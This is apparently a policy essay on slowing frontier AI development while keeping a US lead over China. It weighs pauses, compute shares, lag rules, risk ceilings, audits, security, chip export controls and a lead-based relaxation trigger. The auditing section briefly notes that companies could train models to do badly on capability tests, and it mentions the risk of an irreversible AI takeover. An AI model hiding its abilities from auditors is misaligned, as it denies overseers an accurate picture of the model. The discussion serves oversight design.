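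The third option is the nine-month lag on using new models for AI research. In the group's modelling, the lag allows faster progress than the compute shares while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. The public would probably get each model before its maker could use it for research. That would give society time to adapt but also let foreign researchers use the newest model first.

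The group considers a ceiling on assessed risk the best of the four if the government can run it well. The limit might be a 1% chance each month that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If the ceiling slowed development so that the same progress took 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as development slowed.

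A ceiling delays companies mostly when their AI models are already dangerous, which is why it ranked last in Gan's model against a rival that keeps racing. The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem, saying that where security is weak, it may be better to spend more time at lower capability levels because rivals then have less to steal.

| Rule | Leakage it limits | Leakage it leaves |
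|---|---|---|
| Pause | New models to copy or steal; customers leaving | Rivals' own research; staff leaving |
| Compute shares | Customers leaving | Distillation; methods in published safety research |
| Nine-month lag | Theft of models built with the newest AI | Foreign use of the newest public models for research |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever the assessors count as a danger | Rivals catching up at the most dangerous stage |

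### How auditors would check each rule

Under a pause or a minimum customer share, auditors would have to confirm that the compute a company reports as serving customers actually serves them. A company could cheat by having an outside firm use its model to generate training data and sell the data back. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule, but would prefer auditors inside each company with the same access as privileged employees.

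Safety research is harder to check because most projects improve both safety and capability, and companies know far more about them than regulators do. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, for example if it revealed a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The requirement would start at about 5% of compute and rise to 25% if it produced useful safety work without too much progress in capability.

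Auditors would test the companies' internal models to see whether the shares were slowing progress enough. Since companies could train models to do badly on the tests, auditors might briefly train a model on AI research tasks to reveal hidden abilities. They could also use AI to search company records for signs of cheating.

Auditors would enforce the lag by examining what each new model was doing and deciding whether that work counted as AI research. The group would exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

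Auditors would have no simple quantity to measure under a risk ceiling, so several assessors would study each company's plans for a coming period. The government would then combine their risk estimates using the same weights for every company. Because the result depends on judgement, a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Favouritism and bribery would be easier to spot with compute shares.

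Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, with mixed results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

Even an evaluator with full access may have no power to stop a system. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders can currently only inspect and warn. They want a named person to have the authority to stop a system, and independent observers to confirm that the stop works.

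### Thresholds and waiting periods

The Institute for Progress proposes incentives for safety work and wider use of existing AI that would begin only once automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. The rule would not burden American developers until it took effect, and its emphasis on wider use would help them keep their customers. But a foreign developer that crossed the same threshold would face no restriction.

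Fist and colleagues would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, set the threshold in consultation with American and foreign companies. They propose giving the center at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside frontier companies. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends working out where a risk comes from before choosing what to restrict, and setting tripwires for when to impose the restrictions.

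Amodei's proposed law would act earlier. It would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or its safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that this kind of blocking power is missing, and the law would supply it.

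Amodei also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. This would use up much less of the lead than a nine-month lag would. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, they would still need another six months to match the models that American researchers could start using after a 90-day wait. But if a company under that wait released its model two months after finishing it, foreign customers could use it for AI research a month before the company could.

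ChinaTalk credits Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with laying out ways for the United States to pace AI development. It treats limits on inputs, such as compute or automated research, as the most representative of such proposals. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview, Leicht argues that a pause wouldn't work but that a coordinated slowdown might. Unlike a voluntary pause by one company, coordination would keep the most careful company from losing ground to its domestic rivals.

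Companies could try to coordinate without waiting for a law. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obstacle because competitors would be agreeing to delay their products.

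### Security before slowing down

If a rival can steal the leader's best model, the leader has no lead to give up by slowing down. A rival that copied the model on the first day of a 12-month pause would have a model as good as the best American one for the whole year, and could use it to build a better one. Better security prevents this theft, but it doesn't stop rivals from buying access to a model or hiring the people who built it.

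Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model to January 2027 and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready, Mynavi News reports. Small-scale internal research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training and inference, and is replacing outside software with its own where it can.

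This order avoids a problem with making security a precondition for any slowdown. Protecting a model from a determined government may take years, and in the meantime companies would keep building models that are more valuable to steal. If a company instead stops scaling up until its security improves, the slowdown frees resources for security work, which protects the lead.

The government could help by setting a common standard for protecting model weights, because without one a thief can target whichever leading company has the weakest protection. The Institute for Progress wants the military, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to agree on guidelines and try them out in a government facility.

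### Limits on copying, renting and buying

So far, it has mostly been companies that have tried to limit distillation. In September, Amodei asked policymakers to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. By then, the Trump administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over it, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Institute for Progress proposes that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress help the companies. The drawback, again, is that rivals who can't copy American models have less reason to slow down when American developers do.

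Rented chips need a different remedy, such as identity checks on cloud customers. Fist and colleagues report that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s through cloud services in Thailand. Identity checks would require cloud providers to establish who each customer is and who owns it, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run such checks on foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

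If Moonshot's rental was legal, the provider would have learned who the customer was from an identity check, but the check alone wouldn't have stopped the rental. Without identity checks, a banned company can get around a ban on remote access by renting through a shell company. The two measures therefore work much better together. They would still miss a customer who split a training run among several providers, unless the providers compared records, and they can't cover clouds that use Huawei's chips. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

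According to thezvi, Amodei wants Congress to pass three chip bills alongside pacing. The AI OVERWATCH Act would codify limits on exports of the best AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling China the older lithography machines its chip factories depend on. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with rented chips.

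Fist and colleagues think tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise America's compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold and add several months to its lead. This fits the institute's earlier figures. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or about 11 months at 3.25 months each, and distillation would offset roughly half of that gain. But the advantage would grow slowly, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have. A government that wanted to use the extra months for a slowdown would need to tighten the controls well before the slowdown began.

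### A rule that relaxes when a rival closes in

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would speed up again if China came close. The United States could also tighten the restriction if China adopted similar rules. A law could state the trigger in advance, as in this example with invented speeds.

The United States starts seven months ahead of China, and the law lifts the restriction when the lead falls to three months. That takes (7 − 3) / (Chinese speed − American speed) months, where a speed of 1 is the normal American rate of progress. The government then needs two months to confirm the drop, and companies need one more to return to full speed.

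| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until trigger | Lead when full speed resumes | Total delay to American progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 | 2.25 months | 9.5 months |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | None | 7 months |
| 0 | 0.58 | 6.9 | 1.25 months | 9.9 months |

A Chinese speed of 0.58 matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. At that speed, the pause lasts nearly ten months, including the three-month response. If China keeps its full speed, the same trigger ends the pause just as the US lead disappears. To resume with a three-month lead, the government would have to set the trigger at six months, and the lead would shrink to that level after only one month.

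Response time matters because the lead keeps shrinking while officials deliberate. Companies could shorten the response time by keeping a training run ready to start, though that would also make the rule easier to break. Ending the slowdown wouldn't restore the lead by itself. If both countries advanced at the same speed afterward, the United States would stay barely ahead and would have to use its chips to widen its lead before it could safely slow down again.

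Officials would also need a better measure of the lead than public test scores. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to watch Chinese laboratories, chip companies and data centres, and to warn leaders when Chinese development poses an imminent risk. The starting estimate matters as much as later measurements. If the trigger were a three-month lead and China continued at full speed, a pause would reach the trigger after one month from a starting lead of four months, or after six months from a starting lead of nine.

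### What is law in December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | In force |
| Restrictions on Chinese use of overseas data centres | In force since 19 November |
| Published safety frameworks | Required of large developers by California's SB 53 |
| Internal controls, oversight teams and external auditors | Voluntary, under the White House Accord |
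| Outside evaluators inside companies | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next | Voluntary trial at Anthropic |
| MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | Bills before Congress |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Rule proposed in January 2024 |
| Compute shares, longer waits, risk ceilings and lead triggers | Proposals only |

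The measures already in force restrict foreign developers or require disclosure, and none limits how fast an American company may develop AI. The six companies in the accord could leave it without breaking any law. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

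The three chip bills are further along than any pacing rule. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators planned to include them in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress also has bills on transparency. Fist and colleagues write that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports would help an auditor enforce a later limit.

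Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, though the company may still use them for safety and security research during the wait. Mynavi News reports that Amodei calls the wait a first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks gives researchers time for a first look at a model but would delay development very little.

### Objections and replies

Critics of conditional rules can point to a clause in OpenAI's safety framework, which Rodriguez sums up as a warning that if others cut corners, OpenAI might have to as well. Because some rival will nearly always be careless, a national rule with a similar exception might lapse as soon as it became expensive, and companies that wanted it lifted would have a strong incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress.

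A numerical trigger is harder to abuse than OpenAI's clause because one careless release alone wouldn't activate it. In the example, the restriction lasts between 4 and 16 months before it begins to relax. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a fall of a preset size, and Rosenbacke and colleagues use this comparison to argue for deciding on stops while everyone is calm. The law could also relax only the limit on speed and keep the requirements for security, audits and incident reports. But Congress can change a number in the law, so a trigger gives only limited protection against panic.

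Published safety research may help rivals, since a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful. Withholding the code that reveals a model's design reduces this risk but may also make the published work harder to use. The AI Futures Project suggests instead that companies keep the research private, while auditors check that it concerns safety and estimate how much it improves the companies' models. That would leak less, but the auditors would have to make the difficult judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

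Some leakage of safety research is welcome because it can make a follower safer, as in Gan's model. Publishing ways to detect deceptive AI is therefore likely to do more good than publishing ways to train AI more cheaply, although some projects will produce both.

Chip controls conflict with the longer-term aim of an agreement with China. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Chinese government already suspects that this is the purpose. The Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI with technological barriers (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told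 NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

In reply, Salib proposes that the United States use the controls as leverage by threatening to throttle Chinese AI unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. The Institute for Progress likewise thinks a larger lead would strengthen America's position in negotiations. This would work only if China believed that agreeing would ease the pressure. The AI OVERWATCH Act could make that harder to promise, because a president can loosen a regulation but needs Congress to repeal a law. Congress could let the president suspend the limits once inspectors had confirmed that China was complying with a deal.
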